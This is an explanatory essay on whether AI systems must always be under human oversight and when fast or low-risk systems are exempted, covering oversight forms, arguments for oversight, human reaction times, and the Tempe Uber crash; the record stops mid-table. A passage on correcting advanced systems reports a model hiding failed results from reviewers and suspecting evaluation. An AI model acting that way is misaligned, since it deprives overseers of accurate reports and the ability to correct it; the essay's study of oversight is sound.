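# Whether AI systems should always be under human oversight, and why some fast or low-risk systems are exempted

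## What human oversight means and what "always" could require

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement that lets people understand, correct, limit or stop an AI system. The term covers a doctor who must approve a computer's diagnosis, an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots, an auditor who reads last month's logs, and a company board that permanently withdraws a system. Many laws and ethical codes require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which the law regulates more strictly because of the harm they could do. Other rules exempt systems that act faster than a person can react, or whose mistakes do little harm. Whether such exemptions conflict with a requirement for human oversight depends on what exactly is required, which the term alone does not specify.

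### Five forms, from the single decision outward

An imaginary bank handles two million card payments a day. Its fraud filter, an AI system trained on past frauds, scores each payment while the customer waits at the till, then allows or blocks it. It blocks one payment in a thousand, or 2,000 a day. Some of those blocks are mistakes, as when a customer on holiday finds that their card has stopped working in a restaurant. People can control this filter in five ways, some closer to the individual payment than others.

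The closest form of oversight is approval before action, which specialists call having a human in the loop. The filter proposes a block, and nothing happens until an analyst agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in this position a gate, because the process yields no decision without them. One can therefore test for this form by checking what happens when the analyst does nothing. The bank has approval before action if a doubtful payment stays on hold until someone answers, but not if the block goes ahead after thirty seconds unless someone objects. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale overlooks a difference in kind, since at level 6 the system no longer needs the person. Approval gives the most control over each case, but it is also the slowest form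 of oversight, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high.

Under live supervision (a human on the loop), the filter blocks payments by itself while an analyst watches a dashboard and can step in. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, which can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. The analyst may release a payment or use a stop function, which halts the filter or brings it to a safe state. A block at a shop till takes effect in a fraction of a second, too fast for the analyst to prevent it. But the analyst can catch a run of blocks, for example when the filter starts to refuse every payment at one supermarket chain after a software update. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated approval as today's default, and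 many expected a move to live supervision. One, from the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

Later review happens after decisions have taken effect, whether the delay is short or long. Each morning the bank's analysts read a sample of the payments that the filter blocked or let through the previous day, and they answer customers' complaints. They cannot undo what happened in the restaurant, but they can adjust the filter so that fewer travellers have their payments blocked. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a working case in education, where tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. If the bank holds large transfers overnight and an analyst checks the batch before releasing it, Baum and Laux would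 still class that as live supervision with a lag, because the correction comes before the decision takes effect.

Later review can find problems that the first two forms of oversight are likely to miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour across many cases and then retrain or redesign it, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Fairness between groups is one of the paper's examples of what people monitor across many decisions. If the bank's filter blocked customers with foreign-sounding names twice as often as everyone else, an analyst who judged one payment at a time would probably never notice.

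People can also set limits on the filter before it runs. The bank might let it block single payments but never freeze an account. It might also make the filter hand over to simple fixed rules whenever it refuses more than one payment in a hundred within an hour. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and their example is a car's automatic emergency brake. The brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it, but someone who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance still shapes what it may do. Baum and Laux add that people must be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. Without that condition, ordinary product design would count as human oversight, since designers choose the limits of every manufactured product.

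The form of oversight furthest from individual payments is usually called human in command. It is the power to decide whether the bank uses the filter at all, for which payments, and how much discretion staff have to depart from its output. For example, the bank's management might accept the filter for card payments, refuse to extend it to mortgage applications, and withdraw it after a bad month.

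Most organisations will want several of these forms of oversight at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them according to the stakes, with individual cases needing approval only if they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The bank could require an analyst to approve any transfer above 10,000 euros, have staff supervise ordinary card payments live, and make a manager responsible for the filter as a whole.

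### How European documents defined the forms

Some of the confusion about the term "human in the loop" comes from its mixed origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback that developers use to train the model. Two people can therefore agree that a system has a human in the loop when one means a commander and the other means someone who labels photographs.

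In Europe the standard definitions come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The first of the seven requirements in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is human agency and oversight, which organisations can achieve through three approaches. Human in the loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group says is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. Human in command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, restates all three approaches and the caveat about human in the loop in its non-binding guide to the AI Act.

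That remark is a narrower concession than a company might hope for, because it concerns only intervention in every decision cycle and does not rule out the other two approaches. The group also said that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, a consultation document that led to the AI Act, held that the right type and degree of oversight depends on a system's intended use and its effects on people. It gave four examples of possible forms of oversight. One was to impose operating constraints during design, such as a rule that a driverless car must stop when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable. The 2019 guidelines had included design-stage work under "on the loop", but the White Paper listed it separately from real-time monitoring, so limits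 that people set in advance counted as a form of oversight in their own right.

| Form | Term in the 2019 guidelines | Example in the 2020 White Paper | Term in Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Human in the loop | Refusal of social security benefits, which takes effect only after a person validates it | Human in the loop (a gate) |
| Live supervision | Human on the loop | A stop button in a driverless car | Synchronous human on the loop (a switch) |
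| Later review | No separate term | Refusal of a credit card, with human review possible afterwards | Asynchronous human on the loop |
| Built-in limits | Human on the loop, in its design part | A driverless car that must stop in low visibility | Anticipatory human on the loop |
| Decision whether to use the system | Human in command | None | None |

Some writers define oversight more narrowly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines it as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS accepts that oversight can also happen before deployment but concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still act before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux narrow the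 term differently. They consider a person whose click the process needs to function a component of that process, and they treat overseeing it as a separate role outside it, even if one employee fills both.

Both points are fair, but neither is a good starting point for deciding which systems to exempt. If oversight meant only real-time supervision, a fast system with strict limits and daily audits would lack oversight by definition, and the dispute would be over before anyone examined the system. Rule-makers do better to define oversight broadly and then state which form the rule requires.

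### Two readings of "always"

Calls for permanent oversight are often loosely worded. The UN library's summary of the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which UNESCO (2021) adopted, includes the phrase "always remembering the importance of human oversight of AI systems". A reader could take this "always" in two ways.

The weak reading of "always under human oversight" requires every AI system to have an accountable person who can change it or stop it, even if that person never uses this power. The strong reading requires a person to review every decision the system makes.

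Under the weak reading, the bank needs someone such as a head of fraud prevention who understands the filter well enough to recognise when it is failing, has the authority to change its thresholds or shut it off, and can be reached at night and on weekends. The bank would have to do more than put a name on an organisation chart, but one person and a few deputies can meet the requirement.

Under the strong reading, an analyst must look at every payment. If each look takes thirty seconds, two million payments a day require about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly 2,400 analysts working seven hours each. If the review must come first, every customer also waits at the till for an answer. Reviewing only the 2,000 daily blocks would take about 17 hours, which two or three analysts can manage. A defender of the strong reading might consider this enough because only blocks hurt a customer, but nobody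 would then look at the frauds that the filter let through, and letting a payment through is a decision too. If the blocks also take effect at the till before anyone examines them, the bank has moved from approval to later review.

The bank can therefore hold, without contradicting itself, that its filter must always be under human oversight and that nobody should review every payment.

The bank's staff could also review every decision without controlling the system. This would happen if the bank rented its filter from a supplier, and its analysts had to confirm every decision but could neither change the filter nor switch it off. The bank would then have oversight on one reading but not on the other.

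The reviews may also be ineffective because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, an analyst might see a high fraud score and press "confirm" without looking for signs that the payment was genuine. The EDPS concludes that when operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Baum and Laux likewise hold that a person who only rubber-stamps decisions is in the loop but is not an overseer. The strong reading therefore requires judgement in each case, which takes longer than a click and so requires even more staff.

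Depending on its wording, an "exemption from human oversight" can release a system from the strong reading alone or from both readings. If a law excuses banks from human approval wherever a block must take effect within a second, the filter is exempt only from the strong reading, and the bank must still have someone who can stop it. If the law instead leaves out every system whose errors cause no more than minor inconvenience, the filter may be exempt from both. The bank would probably keep someone in charge of it anyway, but the law would not require it. The 2020 White Paper took the second approach. It proposed mandatory oversight for high-risk applications and, for the rest, a voluntary quality label on top of existing law.

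The scope of an exemption should depend on the reason for it. Some systems act too fast for a person to approve each action, and often too fast for live supervision. People can still set limits beforehand, read the logs the next day or withdraw the system, so speed justifies an exemption only from the strong reading of "always". Low stakes can justify a broader exemption, because oversight of any kind may not be worth the effort when little harm is possible.

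Another response is to grant no exemption at all. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, told the Commission in its comments on the White Paper that the law should entirely restrict the use of a system where technical features or limits of knowledge and capacity prevent meaningful oversight, especially in sensitive social domains. That would be a severe response to a card payment failing in a restaurant, but it would be much harder to dismiss for a filter that stopped people's benefit payments.

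## Reasons for putting a human over every AI system

AI Now's refusal to allow exemptions makes sense only if a human overseer would achieve something, and what the overseer would achieve varies from case to case. A bank needs staff who look at individual cases if it wants to release wrongly blocked payments, and a manager with authority over the whole payment filter if it wants someone to answer to the regulator. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the many roles a human might play and want policymakers to choose among them instead of carelessly adding a person.

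Supporters of human oversight give four main reasons: humans catch errors, people deserve a human decision on matters that affect them, someone must answer for harm, and people must be able to correct advanced systems whose values may be flawed. Manis (2026) reports in *Il controllo umano sull'IA è sempre necessario?* that researchers often regard oversight as a fundamental safeguard even outside the AI Act's high-risk class. On this view, the form and intensity of oversight can vary, but some oversight should always remain.

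### Catching errors

The argument from error holds that AI systems make mistakes, that a person would recognise some of them, and that this person could correct them without making too many new ones. A case publicised by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and retold in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) shows the argument's appeal. Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The system had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only when one person looked into the result.

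The third premise is the weak one. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 payments that the imaginary bank's filter blocks each day are genuine. An analyst reviews all 2,000, recognises half of the mistakes, and wrongly releases one in ten of the real frauds. The review corrects 200 errors and creates 160, so the total falls from 400 to 360. Now suppose the bank buys a better filter, which makes only 100 mistakes in 2,000 blocks. The same analyst corrects 50 of them but releases 190 frauds, and the total rises from 100 to 240. At these rates, reviewing every block increases the number of errors once fewer than about one block in six is a mistake. (A missed fraud may of course cost more than a blocked dinner, or less.)

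Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, thinks something like this has already happened. US federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked as a very simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, and differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove the sentences were wrong. Flint, Michigan, is a clearer example. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes, and the people who then made the decisions found far fewer of them.

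In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it ironic that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, in fields such as health care and transport, even though there is significant evidence that automation works there. Trying to fix an algorithm's failings by adding a human creates a new system of person and machine, which has its own problems. Crootof and colleagues call this approach the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

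A defender of oversight can answer that the bank should not have asked its analyst to review everything. The person who helped Catherine Taylor checked a result that somebody had reason to doubt. Suppose that 100 customers complain about the better filter, of whom 60 are right and 40 are fraudsters. With the same skill as before, the analyst frees 30 genuine payments and releases 4 frauds, so the day's errors fall from 100 to 74. Whether real overseers are that good is an empirical question, but the argument from error supports having a human check the cases where people are likely to know something that the system does not. The check can come afterwards if the bank can undo its mistakes, but otherwise it has to come before the decision takes effect.

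### The right to a human decision

Some people would want human oversight even of a perfectly accurate machine. They argue that decisions that seriously affect someone's life should respond to that person as an individual, so somebody must be able to hear the person's reasons, and that a machine sorting people by statistical patterns cannot do this. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue against replacing flawed human judgment with algorithms, because decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates leaves out.

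The idea is older than modern AI. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, a French law of 1978 first banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. An EU directive adopted a version of that rule, and in 2016 the EU included it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

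*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces this right to political culture by comparing how Europe and the United States made their data protection and privacy law. European law created a subtle right to a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person whose data the computer processes. US law encouraged full automation, which it treated as a source of fairness and objectivity. The contrast has since softened a little. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computed risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

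Jones's history explains where the right came from, but not whether legislators in a third country should adopt it. If two societies drew opposite conclusions about the same machines, facts about the machines are not enough to decide the question.

Huq finds no justification that holds in general. The article, which deals with decisions by the state, examines four candidates: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society such as the concentration of power. On dignity, Huq argues that, contrary to the usual assumption, an impersonal machine could be more dignified than a crowded welfare office or criminal court, where a powerful stranger may judge a person in minutes, air their failings in public, and take a dislike to them. On giving reasons, Huq accepts that Catherine Taylor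 had information the system lacked, but replies that a rule should be judged by the whole mix of wrongful decisions it produces, and that human review may add to them.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of decisions that call for moral judgment, or for which nobody can define a sensible quantity to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this conclusion and suggests that the public may one day demand government decisions made by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also argues that the right has neither secured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, but would preserve human agency by adding or substituting human involvement "before, after, and above the loop".

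In a footnote, Huq acknowledges a gap in the argument. Some philosophers of law hold that the state's moral authority over citizens depends on letting them take part in decisions about themselves. Huq finds this unconvincing but admits to having no full answer. Error rates will not persuade someone who holds this view, just as a defendant would not give up a trial because a questionnaire convicts fewer innocent people.

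Even so, that defendant needs a hearing rather than a human at every stage. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. An AI system would still make the decision, but the person affected could then dispute it with a human. This seems the most defensible version of the idea, because it serves people who have reasons to offer without requiring humans to review everyone else's case. It works only if the reviewer can change the result and the delay does no lasting damage, which is usually true of a week's wait over a refused loan but not over an eviction.

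The right protects people only from decisions about them, so it gives no reason to put a human over a system that schedules a factory's maintenance or sorts parcels.

### Someone must answer for harm

When an AI system causes harm, someone must be able to explain what happened, compensate the victim and, if necessary, take the punishment. Software such as a fraud filter cannot be held responsible, so a person or an organisation must be accountable for every AI system, even a parcel sorter. This argument covers more systems than the right to a human decision does.

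UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI asks member states to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. It says people may choose to cede control to a system in limited contexts, but humans always keep ultimate responsibility. But it says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse.

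UNESCO says responsibility must exist for every AI system, but it asks for a human to make the actual decision in only a small class of cases. The words "as a rule" leave some room for exceptions even in those cases, which could include a car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian.

Requiring someone to answer for harm may put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compared the human nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over how the system behaved.

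One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had given pilots few chances to practise flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

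The same could happen at the bank without anyone intending it. An analyst who must clear 700 blocked payments in a seven-hour shift has 36 seconds for each. If a block she confirms leaves a traveller unable to pay a hospital, the bank has a record naming her, but probably none naming the manager who set the quota. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the GDPR comes without guidance on judging the quality of human review after an automated decision. A law that requires a reviewer but sets no standard for the review lets companies cheaply employ someone to take the blame.

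Elish's objection rules out one way of meeting the demand for accountability, but not the demand itself. Before holding a person responsible, a court or regulator should ask whether that person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The analyst had too little of each, while the head of fraud prevention, who can change the thresholds, hire more staff or withdraw the filter, had enough of all three. Whoever decides whether and how to use the system should therefore be accountable, along with the company itself, as UNESCO's wording allows. This requires good records, but not a person watching each decision.

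### Correcting systems whose values may be flawed

The remaining argument concerns AI systems far more capable than a fraud filter. It holds that people must keep the ability to correct such a system because training can give it flawed values without anyone noticing, developers cannot yet check its values reliably, and a capable system acting on bad values could do enormous harm. Developers themselves accept the second premise. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors before its stock market launch that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

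Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, even before ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because present models may hold mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers or resist retraining or shutdown.

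A rough calculation with invented numbers helps explain why one might rank oversight above ethics. Suppose that a model with good values loses 1 unit of benefit by always accepting correction, because its overseers sometimes stop it from doing something worthwhile, and that a model with bad values would do 100 units of harm if nobody could correct it. Accepting correction is then the better policy whenever the chance of bad values exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the overseers notice only half of the bad models in time, the threshold rises to about 2%. A developer who cannot verify a model's values is unlikely to be 98% or 99% sure that they are good.

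A critic can reply that a model that defers to its overseers will do so even when they are foolish or malicious, and that the calculation above assumes they are neither. Anthropic partly answers this objection by asking for deference only to legitimate oversight, which excludes someone who steals the model. It openly accepts that there may still be cases in which a model would have done better to resist. This is reasonable as long as people can restrain one another, through courts, elections and rival institutions, better than they can restrain an AI system whose values they cannot inspect.

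Governments have begun to make the same demand. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would have four guardrails: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

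The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) supports the weak reading of Burnham's "always" rather than the strong one. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that there has to be "control at every level", which he explained as AI doing what people want, and people being able to tell when it goes wrong and intervene. The phrase alone sounds like it requires a person at each step, but the bank could have the control he described without reading any payments in advance. None of the four guardrails requires human approval of individual decisions.

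Burnham was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Even the weak reading demands a lot in this case. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. Its leaders warned that nobody can reliably show that today's safety methods will still work on much more powerful models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) adds that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that someone was examining it. An overseer's ability to stop a system is of little use if the system hides the reasons for stopping it.

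Nobody knows how to guarantee Burnham's principle, but it still has meaning because it sometimes forbids things. If people cannot tell when a system is going wrong, they do not control it, and a government committed to Burnham's principle should restrict that system until they can tell. AI Now's position no longer looks severe for such systems.

The argument barely applies to the fraud filter, which cannot resist the bank's staff and has no plans that a shutdown would disrupt. The bank still needs to be able to switch the filter off because, like any machine, it can malfunction.

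### The weakest oversight that serves each purpose

Someone deciding how to oversee a particular system can start from its purpose and look for the form of oversight that achieves that purpose with the least intervention in individual decisions.

| Purpose of the overseer | Weakest form of oversight that serves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors that people can undo | Later review of complaints and a sample of decisions | Analysts read a selection of yesterday's blocked payments |
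| Catch errors that people cannot undo | Live supervision, if a person has time to step in; otherwise approval before action | Staff check a batch of large transfers before the bank releases it |
| Give people a human decision | Later review on request, by someone who can hear reasons and change the result | A loan officer reconsiders an automated refusal |
| Keep deliberate life-and-death decisions with people | Approval before action | A doctor decides whether to end life support |
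| Make someone answer for harm | Decision whether to use the system, with records of how it behaved | The head of fraud prevention can change or withdraw the filter |
| Correct advanced systems whose values may be flawed | Live supervision with a stop function that the system cannot evade | A laboratory's staff monitor a model that helps to train its successor, and can halt it |

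## Whether a human can act in time

The usual argument for exempting fast systems from human oversight is that a stop button cannot prevent a harm that happens before anyone can press it. Part of this argument can be checked by comparing the time a person needs to act with the time the situation allows. The implications are more disputed, because some forms of oversight don't depend on quick reactions, and some fast systems could run more slowly.

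### The time-window test

The time window runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which intervening still helps. Within it, a person has to notice the sign, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. Even a button press in a laboratory involves a sequence of this kind, according to *A Comparative Study on Visual Choice Reaction Time for Different Colors*. A person can therefore intervene in time only if

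time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time window

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead. Once the brakes are applied hard on a dry road, the car needs 14 metres to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, the car covers about 21 metres first, which leaves only 4 metres for braking, and it hits the child at about 42 km/h. An automatic brake that responds in 0.2 seconds starts braking after about 3 metres and stops the car about 8 metres short of the child.

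To stop in time, the car would have to start braking within 0.8 seconds, but the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If a law required the driver to approve each use of the automatic brake, the brake would be useless in this situation.

Whether a human can act in time depends on which harm they are trying to stop, and on whether reducing it counts. Hitting someone at 42 km/h is less dangerous than hitting them at 50, so a human has longer to reduce the harm than to prevent it. The imaginary bank's analysts cannot stop the fraud filter from wrongly blocking a single payment at a till, but they can halt a run of wrong blocks. Suppose a faulty update makes the filter refuse every payment at a supermarket chain that accounts for 1% of the bank's payments, or about 14 a minute. If an analyst notices after five minutes and needs another ten to find the cause and halt the filter, about 210 payments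 fail instead of the 20,000 that would have failed in a day. It therefore makes little sense to call the filter as a whole "too fast for human oversight".

### How quickly people react

People take about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 after correcting for equipment delays. They knew what would appear and how to respond, so they had almost nothing to understand or decide. Real supervision takes longer because it requires more of both.

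Marc Green, a psychologist who studies accidents, reviewed research on braking in 2000. He estimated that drivers need 0.7 to 0.75 seconds to react when they know exactly what signal to expect, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them, such as an object that suddenly moves into their path.

People who have been watching a machine drive, or doing something else while it drives, need even longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Across studies, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers, the average was much shorter, at 1.14 seconds, possibly because their drivers expected to intervene.

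These figures measure the time until the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake, when the car may not yet be under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about 7 seconds in all. In the slowest case, regaining control alone took more than 21 seconds.

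A designer should not set the time window equal to the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues note that most drivers take over quickly but some need far longer, so they propose adding a buffer to the expected time. In the studies they compared, the recommended windows were 6 seconds longer than the drivers' average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A quick response may also be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another study in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

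Some real cars fall far short of these figures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles that asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. A driver who relied on the warning would almost certainly have reacted too late, yet the manufacturer could truthfully say that a human was supervising and had been warned.

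### The argument from speed to exemption

In 1865, Britain's Locomotives Act required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of self-propelled vehicles on roads. In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer (2026) argues that lawmakers risk repeating this mistake when they demand that a human review AI decisions before they take effect. Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, thinks such reviews would waste AI's great strength, the speed of its analysis. He would rather governance acted as "the brakes that let AI run at pace".

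Palmer objects to only one of the four common requirements he finds for meaningful review, that it come before the decision takes effect. The other three are that the reviewer be able to change the outcome, understand the system, and examine the evidence instead of deferring to the output. He would apply these to the oversight system as a whole and give people ways to contest a decision and have it corrected quickly. To prevent an AI system from repeating the same error thousands of times, he recommends testing before deployment, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. A different AI model could also review some of the decisions. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, Palmer would keep a human who can hear the person and change the outcome.

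The history of the red flag supports this moderate version better than a general exemption, because lawmakers replaced a safeguard that held vehicles to walking pace with ones that allowed higher speeds, and left a person in control. The man with the flag warned other road users while a driver steered the vehicle behind him. When Parliament freed light vehicles from the walking escort in 1896, they still had drivers, who were subject to a speed limit of 14 miles per hour. Driving licences followed in 1903.

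Palmer criticises the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, for taking a stricter view. In a 2025 resolution, the Assembly said that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can only get a remedy after they have felt the effects of a decision. This is a good objection to automated evictions, and Palmer largely accepts it by making an exception for serious decisions, but it is weak when applied to automated blocks on card payments, which the bank can reverse with a phone call.

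People may also fail to keep up because they do not understand what they see. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller, 2025), an editorial in a biotechnology journal, concludes that "complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts". It emphasises the complexity and opacity of modern AI more than its speed. In the time-window test, these lengthen the time a person needs to understand the system, perhaps indefinitely, and slowing the system down would not help someone who could not make sense of its output in a week. The editorial still holds that collaboration between humans and AI, along with trustworthy design, can preserve accountability and safety.

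Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard, even in emergencies. His example is a police dispatch system that sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Officers can override individual recommendations, but this doesn't fix the cause, which may be biased training data or a poor measure of risk. Santoro concludes that people should make the important choices before deployment and managers should monitor the results. This is persuasive for errors that follow a pattern. But he also wants designers to build the cues that experienced responders use into the model, which is possible only for cues someone has already identified. In an unfamiliar emergency, a person on the spot may notice something that nobody thought to include.

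These writers would all keep human oversight but move it to before or after the system acts, when people have time for it.

### What speed leaves in place

Even when nobody has time to approve an action, people can set limits in advance, switch the system off or review its behaviour later. Suppose a car's automatic brake sometimes mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. No driver could cancel the first false stop in time, but if 30 cars brake hard at the same bridge within a week, engineers can find the fault and correct it in every car.

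These alternatives have weaknesses too. Later review cannot help people harmed by the first error, and built-in limits only cover dangers that the designers foresaw. A stop function must leave the system in a safe state, and a car that switches itself off in the fast lane of a motorway is not in one. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind. If the first error could be grave and irreversible, reviewing the logs afterwards cannot replace real-time oversight. In that case, the developer needs strong evidence from testing and tight limits on what the system may do, or should not use the system at all.

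People can also divide a system's actions by their consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what a system can do without additional authorisation, so that people can focus on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Under this approach, a system that performs routine actions quickly would still need approval for the rare, serious ones.

### Speed as a choice

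A system's speed is a design decision, though developers sometimes treat it as fixed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) accepts that people cannot monitor a system in real time if it acts faster than they can react, but suggests that developers may need to limit the speed or scope of its decisions to what human supervisors can handle. In the example of the child in the road, reducing the car's speed from 50 km/h to 30 would lengthen the time window from 0.8 seconds to 2.4. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would then stop with more than 7 metres to spare.

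Software can often wait for a human to review its decision, and whether it should depends on how much harm the delay does and how much the review achieves. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the bank's large transfers is fraudulent, that the average fraud is worth 20,000 euros, and that analysts catch half of the frauds. Reviewing a transfer then saves 10 euros on average, which could pay for a few minutes of an analyst's time and compensate for a night's delay. With the same rates of fraud and detection, reviewing a 40-euro card payment saves 2 cents, which doesn't justify keeping a customer waiting at the till. Only the card payments need a decision in a fraction of a second, although both systems could decide that quickly.

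Sometimes the people responsible for a system cannot choose its pace. A missile defence must respond before the missile arrives, and a switch that cuts the current to a broken power line must act before a spark starts a fire. A trading firm could slow its software, but it would lose business to rivals that did not. Palmer warns that organisations with sensible controls will overtake those that insist on reviewing everything. But if competition is the only obstacle to slowing down, that is a reason to impose the same delay on all firms instead of exempting them.

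### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 70 km/h, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

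| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, where she had put her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and fails to predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up at the road |
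| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes control | Starts to steer left |

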